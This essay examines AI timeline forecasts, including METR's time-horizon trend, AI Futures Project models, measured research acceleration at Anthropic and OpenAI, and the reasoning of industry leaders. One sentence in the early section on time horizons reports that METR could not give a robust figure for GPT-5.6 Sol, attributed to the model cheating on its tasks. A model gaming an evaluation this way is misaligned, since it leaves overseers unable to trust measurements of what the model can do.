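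An eight-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about eight hours. Models usually finish much faster, and a model with that horizon can't necessarily do everything a person can do in a day. The 50% in a 50% horizon is an average across tasks, so the success rate on any one task can be much higher or lower. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

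Finally, METR plots the horizons of leading models on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. For 2019 to 2025, it was 196 days. In January 2026, METR enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks (METR, 2026). On the new set, the doubling time is 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The old set gave 165 and 109 days for the same periods, so some of the apparent speed-up came from the choice of tasks.

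The latest time horizons are very long by the standards of 2025 and very uncertain. GPT-4's was under four minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, which Amodei cited in January, is now estimated at 320 minutes, with a range of 170 to 729. Its successor, Opus 4.6, scored about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives its range as 5.3 to 66 hours and explains that the test set is nearly saturated. At one doubling every 131 days, going from 5.3 to 66 hours would take about 16 months. METR's David Rein, quoted in Understanding AI, stressed that METR meant it when it called the measurement "extremely noisy".

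In spring 2026, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached a time horizon of "at least 16 hours", which METR called the upper end of what it could measure. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long. In June, METR could not give a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Metavert attributes this to the model cheating on the tasks.

### Problems with the measuring stick

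When METR enlarged its task set, it had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The other lengths are estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much problems like this affect the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were much less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the spread between people could move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. At the 131-day doubling time, a factor of 2.3 shifts a forecast date by about five months. A wrong doubling time would distort a five-year forecast far more.

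A subtler problem is that equal steps on the chart may not be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed all 228 tasks and found that for AI systems, tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard as tasks that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models moved through this easier range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a time horizon of about an hour, in early 2025, so some of the fast growth in those years may just reflect how easy that range was.

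In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's summary of the results, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at work that requires judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

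This matters for dates because most of the jobs people forecast are unlike METR's tasks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch's office. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch's index. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) found that horizons extrapolated from benchmarks, at 80% success, were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figures and 41 times as long as Google's.

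A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 22 months at the 131-day rate. If real work improves as fast as the benchmark, Naam's objection delays the forecast by about two years and changes nothing else. If the gap is growing, as Naam thinks, the delay gets longer every month. A few months of company data can't settle whether the gap is growing, but that is the part of the objection forecasters most need to answer.

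### Greenblatt's trend line

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, used a trend line to forecast dates. He had thought progress that year might be very fast, perhaps enough for an eight-hour time horizon by then, but GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. He calculated that the horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, every 185 in 2024 and every 210 over the longer run, and guessed 170 for the next two years. From this he estimated that models would reach a horizon of two working weeks around the start of 2028, and one-month tasks with 80% reliability about four years after the forecast.

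Anyone with METR's spreadsheet could check all of this, but no chart shows how long the later steps will take. Greenblatt thought it would take about two more years to get from one-month benchmark tasks to AI that fully automates research engineering, and then another three to 18 months to automate all AI research. He lowered his probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

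Since his forecast, METR has enlarged its task set, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. A 170-day doubling time, starting from GPT-5's original score, would have put the best model at just under five hours in February 2026, when Opus 4.6 scored about 12. The low end of Opus 4.6's range, 5.3 hours, is close to his line, so the miss may be smaller than it seems.

Greenblatt also described a disagreement with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project. Kokotajlo gave about a 35% chance that the curve would bend upwards, with doublings coming twice as fast on average as Greenblatt expected until models reached one-month tasks. Greenblatt, looking at the same data points, gave this a 10 or 15% chance. METR prefers a straight line because it fitted models up to March 2025 well. It rejects an S-shaped curve because it has seen no slowdown, though it concedes that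 the early part of such a curve looks exponential.

### The AI Futures model

Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Their forecasts since December 2025 come from a formal model. Its central quantity is effective compute, which grows as companies buy chips and researchers find better methods. AI's ability rises with effective compute. As AI becomes more able, it does more of the coding and research, which makes effective compute grow faster.

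The main milestone is the Automated Coder. A company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the original version, the forecaster chose the time horizon such an AI would need, and the model used METR's trend to calculate the effective compute needed to reach it.

The December model put the median three to five years later than the group's earlier model did, mostly because the group had changed its modelling, in particular how much it thought AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. Very little of the shift came from new measurements.

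Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. This was partly because new models and METR's new task set led Kokotajlo to shorten his estimate of the present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. But he also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 impressed him.

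A rough estimate of the effect of these two changes assumes that the best model has an 80% horizon of one hour and ignores any speed-up from AI. Reaching three working years, or 6,000 hours, takes 12.6 doublings, which is 69 months at the old rate. Reaching one working year at the new rate takes 44 months. Lowering the threshold alone would have saved about 9 months, and the faster doubling alone about 19. So most of the change in the forecast came from a measured trend, but a good part came from one person's opinion of one model.

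The group also gives builders' opinions a little weight. In its April update, it noted that some respected researchers at AI companies still expected automated AI research sooner than the group did. It reasoned that if nobody inside the companies thought an Automated Coder possible by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt that date.

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) no longer trusted the time-horizon threshold. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they admitted that nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite one would be enough. They now prefer to extend the trend in uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. In the simple version, the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's inputs were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and an Automated Coder arriving when uplift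 reaches 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 21 months and gives a date of May 2028.

Raising the requirement from 20 to 32, the figure in the full model, adds less than four months, which is why the group likes the method. The date is more sensitive to the estimate of current uplift. With the 4-fold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in a survey, the date is autumn 2027. With 1.2, the upper end of what METR had measured in its repeated experiment with programmers, it is spring 2029. Programmers' estimates of their own speed-up are now one of the most important inputs, although METR's first trial showed that such estimates are unreliable.

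The forecasters then adjust the model's results. Brendan Halstead's version gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, which he thought too confident, so he lowered it to 60%. Lifland pushes his dates later to allow for mistakes in the model that he hasn't found.

### How much AI speeds up research

The model's dates moved again in November. METR had spent time inside Anthropic to judge how much AI was accelerating the company's research, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), ability was advancing about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration.

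Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of that by November. All of them now expect an AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given even odds that it would arrive before 2029.

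The new dates still depend heavily on the method. Keeping only the model's simulated futures that match the 1.7 gives a median of February 2027. Extending the recent trend in research skill in a straight line gives July or September 2027, and extending the speed-up reported by staff gives mid-2028.

The 1.7 is also uncertain, because it combines a rough measurement with a guess. Globaia, which also summarised the assessment, notes that adding other labs' models to the comparison lowers the acceleration in METR's trend from a factor of 2 to 1.4. If AI caused 80% of that smaller acceleration, it would be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.3. METR saw a case for either figure. The lower one is closer to the truth if Anthropic trailed its rivals in 2025, but too low if the rivals had tuned their earlier models more closely to the tests.

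A forecaster also has to decide whether the present speed-up will compound. Economists of AI often reduce this question to one number, the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when research effort doubles. Above 1, each round of improvement produces enough extra research to make the next round faster, and below 1 the speed-up dies out. The published estimates in Ho's review fall on both sides of 1. He adds that if the best improvements help only at large scale, automated researchers would soon be waiting for chips. In a July 2026 report for Epoch, Phil Trammell raised another limit, which is that millions of AI researchers would still have to divide up their work and combine the results.

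METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop progress from accelerating further, according to Mowshowitz. It also said that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic had redacted most of what METR found most informative.

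## What insiders know that outsiders do not

Anyone can extend a scaling curve or a trend line, but companies keep many of the data points private. METR could include Anthropic's unreleased models in its analysis only because Anthropic gave METR's staff access. How much the missing data handicaps other outsiders depends on how well they can guess it and how soon the companies publish it anyway.

### What companies keep back

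METR's list of what it saw at Anthropic is a good guide to the information a company holds. The list, which Mowshowitz quotes, includes measurements from pre-training and RL, the compute used for each, benchmark scores for internal models, analyses of how much AI speeds up the work, and forecasts of a future model's results. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

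METR quotes Anthropic as saying that it redacted parts of METR's report to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The numbers most useful to forecasters would often help competitors too, so companies will probably keep withholding them.

### Guessing the missing numbers

Training compute is the easiest quantity for outsiders to estimate. If a company has disclosed a model's number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D), outsiders can estimate it as 6 × N × D operations. Otherwise they usually multiply the number of chips by each chip's top speed, the length of the run, and the share of top speed that chips reach in practice. The inputs come from company statements, news reports and leaks.

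Suppose the best evidence is that a company used 80,000 to 120,000 chips for 80 to 110 days and got 30 to 45% of their top speed. The highest estimate of total compute is then about three times the lowest, so a guess in the middle could be wrong by a factor of about 1.75 either way. With compute growing fivefold a year, an error of that size equals about four months of growth. Under Hoffmann's formula, it would change the predicted loss of a model like Chinchilla by only about 1%.

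Errors of this size have little effect on a long trend line, but they matter when explaining a recent change. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR had seen the compute figures and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. An outsider whose estimates might be off by a factor of 1.75 would have struggled to rule out that obvious explanation.

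Internal scaling curves are much harder to guess, because a company's products don't reveal its models' loss on private test text. According to Cotra and Denain's fit, OpenAI's pre-training loss began falling much faster in February 2026, but the company didn't publish the measurements until November. During those nine months, outsiders could score OpenAI's released models on public tests but could not see the change in the loss curve.

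### A crystal ball that sees 2.5 months ahead

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, where Greenblatt works, has tried to estimate the whole gap. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, he compares taking a job at a frontier company, and learning what its employees learn, with owning a crystal ball that shows him everything he would know n months from now as an outsider. His median guess is that the two would be equally useful to him if n were 2.5.

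He reaches the figure by judgement, after considering three kinds of inside information. He thinks the most important kind is about safety: how companies train a model's character, what goes wrong when they do, and whether their leaders would respond well to evidence of a dangerous model. He ranks knowledge of what new models can do second, because companies now tend to release models soon after they finish testing them. He ranks algorithms last because he doubts that the leading companies have much "secret sauce". Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are not far behind the closed ones despite less compute and worse data.

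He also acknowledges that employees can't see their competitors' secrets and that companies keep some projects from most of their own staff. He thinks a technical employee closes more than half of the information gap between an outside researcher like him and the chief executive.

Shlegeris says he isn't very sure of his answer, though the company employees he asked gave a similar median, and he would like someone to do a proper survey. He is unusually well informed for an outsider, since he talks to researchers at these companies all the time and sometimes hears what sound like leaks, so the figure is probably larger for someone who only reads the news. But he was asking what would help make AI go well, and the safety knowledge he values most would do little to improve a forecast of when AI will reach some level of ability. For forecasting alone, the figure could be smaller.

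Shlegeris's own counter-examples show how much insiders' lead can vary. OpenAI finished pre-training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. OpenAI had the work that became o1 by November 2023 and kept it secret for about ten months. People at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla result before DeepMind published it, and he thinks it would have helped in predicting progress. OpenAI's staff also seem to have learned well before outsiders that simply scaling up RL on long, multi-step tasks would not produce enormous gains.

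Insiders do not always know much more than outsiders. ChatGPT's reception surprised the people who built it, and DeepSeek-V3 was much better than most employees of American AI companies seem to have expected. In 2026, Anthropic published test results for Mythos Preview about a month after its staff began using the model.

At METR's 131-day doubling time, a 2.5-month lead is a little over half a doubling, so an insider would see time horizons about 1.5 times as long as those of public models. That lead is useful for a forecast about next spring, but it covers only 7% of a three-year forecast.

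But a 2.5-month lead represents more progress when AI is improving faster. If the pace has doubled, the same lead now contains what used to take five months. Shlegeris expects competition to shorten the delay for now, because a company that holds back a good model risks losing ground to its rivals. If one company pulled far ahead, it would have less pressure to release anything, and the delay could become much longer just when outsiders most needed to know what it had built.

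### What companies have published

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began publishing some of their internal measurements. In September, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* that its research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of AI agents for every day of human work. Before June, agents ran for less total time than people worked. An agent that runs for eight hours counts the same whether or not it achieves anything, so the figure is a better measure of use than of progress. Agents did very little high-level planning, and people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

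OpenAI followed this in November with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed 46% of tasks of two to four hours without help in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves finished models to users.

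An outsider can extend these numbers as easily as OpenAI can. If the success rate for the two-to-four-hour tasks rises by as much again in the next seven months, it will be about 70% in May 2027. But OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents. If they had learned to hand over the tasks that agents do well, the success rate would have risen even if the agents had not improved. If they had given the agents harder tasks instead, the rate would understate the improvement. Only OpenAI's staff can look at the tasks to find out.

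Anthropic measures how much of its research and development its own model, Claude, leads. It published the method in September, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into categories. Claude then studied how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded the AI's role on a scale from no AI to AI working entirely alone. Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading a task means roughly that Claude did most of it from a general instruction while people supervised. Claude did none of the measured work entirely alone.

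The company used its model to grade that model's own contribution, so the 26% may be too high. But lenient grading alone would probably not make a flat trend look like a rise from under 1% to 26%, so the increase is more believable than the 26% figure itself.

### Surveys beside trend lines

Anthropic also polled 130 people on its research teams in March 2026, according to *When AI builds itself*. The typical respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on projects they would have been doing anyway. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower. It also reported that the typical engineer contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

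METR had already criticised an earlier survey that Anthropic used in its February risk report. In a May review, METR wrote that the results gave little evidence about the overall level of risk because of the sample size, the coarse questions, Anthropic's framing of them and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. METR's own trial with programmers had shown how inaccurate such answers can be.

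The figure for code may be more informative than it looks. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher writing on his own behalf, used it to estimate how much faster Anthropic's research had become. If engineers spend half their time on work other than coding, and each piece of code needs its share of that other work, even instant coding would only double their code output. An eightfold rise would then mean that the other work has also sped up, or that engineers now produce a lot of code nobody would have bothered to write before. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

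Anthropic also published a trend line for Mythos Preview, using its own version of Epoch's index. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* shows how much the result depended on the new trend's starting point. If the trend begins at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose 1.86-fold, from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. If it begins at Opus 4.6, released only two months before Mythos Preview, growth rose 4.28-fold, from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year. In November, with several more months of data and access to unreleased models, METR estimated a 1.9-fold acceleration on the same index (interval: 1.5 to 2.8). The earlier starting point had therefore given about the right answer in April, but an outsider could not have known from the chart to choose it.

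People disagree about how to reconcile the survey with the trend line. Anthropic estimated that overall progress would double only if AI raised productivity about ten times more than the company had observed. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post on Redwood Research's blog, offers a guess that progress would double if people did their work about five times as fast. If that is right, a true fourfold gain would have brought Anthropic close to doubling its pace by spring, which is one reason to doubt the fourfold figure. Anthropic had published its number, but what that number implied for the forecast depended on a conversion rate from productivity to progress that nobody had measured.

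### Should outsiders defer?

In December 2024, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor gave three reasons to stop deferring to insiders about the future of AI. Reporters had just revealed that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all run into trouble with their next models. Industry leaders who had promised years of further scaling were now saying that something else would drive progress. Narayanan and his colleagues thought it was too early to say that scaling had ended, but they took the sudden reversal as a sign that insiders were guessing like everyone else.

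They argued that private information could put insiders a few months ahead at most, because many companies were close to the state of the art and some published their models. OpenAI's o1, released three months earlier, was already an exception. Since then, the evidence has mostly supported them. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October, Epoch AI estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

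Those gaps understate the insiders' lead in two ways. They leave out the time between a company's first use of a model and its release. Shlegeris also points out that open-weight developers probably trained their models partly on the output of stronger ones, so their methods may lag by more than their scores do.

Unreleased models have also shown abilities that outsiders could not have measured by testing the models on sale. In May 2026, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about distances between points in a plane. OpenAI has since announced further results on open problems in geometry, cryptography and complexity. OpenAI wanted credit for the 2026 result, so it made it public. A company has much less reason to announce how many problems the same model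 failed to solve, and a forecaster needs that number to judge how reliable the ability is.

METR's stay at Anthropic is the closest thing to a direct test of how much private information matters, because many of the people involved had stated their expectations beforehand. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Access changed METR's view a lot. With public models alone, one could argue that the pace had not changed apart from a single jump at Mythos, but adding the internal models made that argument hard to defend.

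Mowshowitz was not surprised, because people inside the companies had been saying for months that progress was speeding up. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document it published with the model. On this question, someone who believed the insiders would have done better than someone who waited for public data. But the question was about the present, and METR's visit does not show that insiders are better at predicting 2030.

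Narayanan and colleagues also argued that the extrapolation behind AI forecasts is too crude to need deep technical expertise, and that academia has as much of that expertise as industry anyway. This argument has held up well. To show where AI was heading, Anthropic started with METR's public time-horizon trend and extended it to tasks that take people weeks. Insiders were also no quicker to notice an important change in the public data. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration on its index to April 2024, seven months before industry leaders were telling reporters that the age of scaling had ended.

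Financial incentives are the last good reason to discount what founders say, though it's unclear how large the discount should be. These incentives don't always bias founders towards hype. Ilya Sutskever had an incentive to talk up scaling while OpenAI needed to raise funds. After he left to start a company with much less capital, he had an incentive to say that scaling was over, and he did.

Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described a significant speed-up from AI, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which METR read. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought this more likely too high than too low, but said a figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. In its review of the risk report, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's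 July models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Companies may want to overstate their progress when raising money and understate it when close to a safety threshold.

Outsiders also have positions to defend. In August 2026, the newsletter that had carried Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor's essay published *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, about a test in which leading agents struggled. The researchers acknowledged that they were known for one side of the debate and that such tests leave a lot of room for interpretation, so they recruited some collaborators who did not share their views and published the disagreements. Anthropic similarly plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, so that they can check its own measures, such as the share of research that Claude leads.

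## What builders say their forecasts rest on

Builders who give a date for advanced AI usually give reasons too, so we can apply the removal test to those reasons, taking out first the curves and trend lines and then the training craft. Eight prominent insiders have discussed their forecasts in public, though one has mostly given a number without a reason.

### Amodei's list of seven

Dario Amodei gives the fullest account. He told Patel in February that he still believes the hypothesis in his 2017 document, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". As he remembers it, the document listed seven items. Five were raw compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, and an objective that still works at enormous scale. The objective is the score that training optimizes, such as the loss in pre-training or the reward in RL. The other two items concerned numerical stability.

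A lab can buy and count compute, data quantity and training time. Choosing an objective takes thought, but labs seldom do it. Data quality and the two numerical items require craft, and Marin's months of loss spikes show how hard the numerical items can be. But Amodei doesn't count those two as sources of progress. He lists them because a failed run wastes compute, and he thinks clever techniques otherwise matter little. So one of the most experienced builders in the field thinks the pace of progress depends on compute and data, and that craft only has to be good enough.

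Most of this argument doesn't depend on training craft. Someone who has never trained a model can look at the same list and charts and conclude that more compute and broader data will bring more ability. That person has to assume that somebody will keep the training runs stable, but Amodei assumes this too.

Builders' forecasts depend much more on the scaling curves than on training craft, and Amodei has given a rough idea of how much. When he first saw scaling work, in 2019, he thought the odds were about 50/50 that it would lead where he hoped. He now gives 90% for a "country of geniuses" within ten years. He was already an expert in 2019, a year before he co-wrote OpenAI's scaling-law paper, so expertise plus a short stretch of curve gave him odds of about 50%. He says the main change since then is that the curves continued and RL began to show one of its own. His company also got better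 at training models over those years, so we can't credit the whole rise to the curves.

He told Patel that the overall exponential had gone roughly as he expected, give or take a year or two, but that he would not have predicted the "specific direction of code". This is consistent with relying on curves, because a loss curve doesn't show which abilities will come first.

### The missing 10% and the hunch

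Amodei attributed about half of the missing 10% to the chance that something outside the technology delays everything, such as turmoil at several companies or an invasion of Taiwan that destroys the chip factories. Neither training craft nor scaling curves help much to predict such events. He attributed the other half to tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like CRISPR or writing a novel.

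For those tasks, he relies on generalisation, meaning that a model trained on checkable tasks also gets better at others. He says Anthropic already sees a substantial amount of it, which is a private observation. He also recalls that GPT-1, trained on a narrow collection of fiction, generalised badly. GPT-2 was trained on a broad scrape of the web, and he says that when he gave it a list of house sizes and prices, it continued the pattern, doing a crude linear regression that nobody had taught it. He expects RL to generalise better too as companies extend it from mathematics contests to code and then to many other kinds of task.

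An outsider can follow this analogy, but someone who watched GPT-2 do the regression can better judge how alike the two cases are. Patel objected that if Amodei trusted generalisation, he wouldn't put so much weight on whether a task can be checked. Amodei conceded that many skills might carry over while some don't. METR's finding in November that models are still weaker at work requiring judgement makes that outcome more plausible for the next few years, though it is weak evidence about 2036.

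The one-to-three-year hunch has less behind it. Amodei described models moving from the level of a smart high-school student to a smart college student and then to early PhD and professional work, but no formula converts a model's loss into a school year. He also mentioned OSWorld, a test of how well models operate a computer, on which he recalled scores rising from about 15% to between 65 and 70% in 15 months. That is about a twelvefold rise in the odds of success. Reaching 95% would take another ninefold rise, or 13 to 14 months at the same pace. An outsider could therefore get "one to two years" for operating a computer, one of the abilities that Amodei said was holding back deployment. Forecasting millions of Nobel-level workers also requires a judgement about what else is missing. Amodei thinks present training methods plus very long contexts "may just be enough", and that there is a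 good chance of solving on-the-job learning within a year or two anyway.

Amodei's date has also moved. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he guessed 2026 or perhaps 2027. His February 2026 forecast of one to three years means 2027 to early 2029. If progress has followed the exponential he expected, he probably underestimated how much progress was needed. Years of correct predictions about the rate would not necessarily correct that error.

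His remark about no longer following the engineering behind very long texts doesn't show that he has lost touch with training recipes, since that engineering concerns running models more than training them. But his confidence rose from 50%, at about the time he knew such details himself, to 90% now that he doesn't, so it can't rest mainly on his own hands-on knowledge. He presumably relies on his engineers, whom he can question and whose record he knows. That is reasonable for a chief executive, but it means the knowledge of training craft behind his forecast is already second-hand when podcast listeners hear it.

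### Sutskever's missing principle

Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, relies on the other ground. He told Patel in November 2025, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that the scaling laws worked. He says pre-training was one particular recipe, which companies loved because more compute and data were sure to give a better result, whereas research might give nothing. But the data is finite, and he doesn't believe that 100 times more scale would transform everything. At fivefold growth a year, 100 times more compute takes a little under three years, so his doubt covers almost the same period as Amodei's hunch. The two men could agree about how far the loss will fall and still disagree about what the resulting model can do.

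Sutskever's main claim is that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". His example is a model that does very well on hard tests but, when asked to fix a bug, introduces a second one, and when asked to fix that, brings back the first. He suspects that companies, without quite meaning to, design their RL tasks with the tests in mind. He compares such a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, but will probably have a less impressive career than a student who did nearly as well after 100 hours.

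Next he asks why people learn from so little data. He thinks evolution might plausibly have prepared them for sight and movement, but mathematics and programming are far too recent for that, and people still learn them reliably. He concludes that people have a better way of learning, which shows that one is possible, and that without it today's methods will "go some distance and then peter out". According to The Decoder (2025), he later clarified that scaling would keep delivering improvements and progress would not stall, but that something important would still be missing.

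Amodei discussed the same puzzle with Patel and came to a different conclusion. He agrees that models need far more text than any person reads. But a model starts from random numbers and a brain doesn't, so he thinks of pre-training as something between evolution and individual learning. He guesses that the puzzle won't matter, because a trained model can learn a lot from a long context. Sutskever's point about mathematics is a good reply to anyone who thinks evolution gave us specific skills, but a weaker reply to Amodei, since evolution could also have produced the general learning method that people now use for mathematics. Neither man's experience shows whether enough pre-training and RL would produce an equivalent method.

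Under the removal test, Sutskever's case survives without the scaling curves, because it never depended on them. Most of it also survives without craft, since a psychologist could have pointed out that people learn from little data and that models make silly mistakes, but he would lose his belief that he knows roughly where to look for the missing principle. He has opinions about that principle but said that "circumstances make it hard to discuss in detail", so this is concealed knowledge in Collins's sense. When Patel asked for a forecast of a system that learns as well as a person, Sutskever said 5 to 20 years and gave no derivation. His argument supports the direction of his forecast, because people show that the goal is possible, but it gives no rate of progress and so no reason to favour 5 years over 20.

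He seems to have changed his mind about how much ideas matter. Patel's earlier interview with him, when he was chief scientist of OpenAI, has a section headed "New ideas are overrated".

### A belief that survives contrary experiments

Patel also asked Sutskever to define research taste, the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing. This is a different skill from keeping a large run stable. Sutskever said he looks for beauty, simplicity and correct inspiration from the brain. For example, he thinks the brain's neurons are more likely to matter than its folds because there are so many neurons. When an idea has all these qualities, he can hold it as a "top-down belief", which sustains him when experiments contradict it.

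Researchers have good reason to sometimes keep an idea despite a contrary result, though this sounds unscientific. The result may come from a bug, and a researcher who always trusts the data will abandon good ideas. Hugging Face's engineers trained SmolLM3 on a trillion tokens with a bug in its initial weights, and the loss fell smoothly throughout. If they had been testing a new idea in that run, they might well have concluded that the idea was poor.

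Suppose a researcher is 80% sure that an idea is good. Tests of good ideas fail half the time because of bugs and bad settings, and tests of bad ideas fail 95% of the time. After one failed test, she should still be 68% sure that the idea is good. That falls to 53% after two failed tests, 37% after three and 14% after five. So a top-down belief can reasonably survive one or two contrary experiments. How many more it can survive depends on how often good ideas fail their tests, which an experienced researcher may know better than anyone.

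Beliefs about when human-like AI will arrive don't go through a series of tests. Nothing that happens next year would count as a failed test of "5 to 20 years", for example. Reputations for taste are also hard to judge, because they are based on successes. Patel introduced Sutskever as a co-author of the biggest results in deep learning, from AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, to GPT-3. Plenty of researchers must have held on to beautiful ideas that didn't work, but podcasters don't interview them about their taste. In Wen's experiment, a panel of researchers picked the better of two ideas only about half the time, which also suggests that this kind of taste is rarer than confidence in it.

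### Straight lines

Other insiders hardly mention skill. In *Three Observations* (February 2025), OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman says that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources spent on training and running it. He thinks the scaling laws behind this hold over many orders of magnitude, so that any amount of money buys predictable gains. He also says that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year. His example shows a faster fall, with the price per token dropping 150-fold between early 2023 and mid-2024, or about 28-fold a year if that took 18 months.

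If intelligence rises with the logarithm of resources, so that each tenfold increase adds one unit, three more units require 1,000 times the resources. Reaching that level takes a little over four years if resources grow fivefold a year, and seven and a half years if they grow 2.5-fold. So the forecast depends on whether spending keeps rising exponentially. In his third observation, Altman argues that the value of each extra unit rises so steeply that he sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. This is an economic argument, so an economist can assess it as well as an engineer can.

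Altman never says how many units separate today's models from AGI (artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that matches people across all kinds of mental work). His first observation therefore supports a direction and a kind of rate, but no date. That makes "perhaps" an important qualifier when he writes that in a decade everyone may be able to accomplish more than today's most impactful person can.

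Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI smarter than people, argued in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". He estimated that bigger training runs and better algorithms each add about half an order of magnitude a year, so effective compute grows about tenfold a year. Over four years, that is a factor of 10,000, not counting the gains he expected from turning chatbots into agents. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler, and expected another jump of that size. He wrote that the essay drew on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip.

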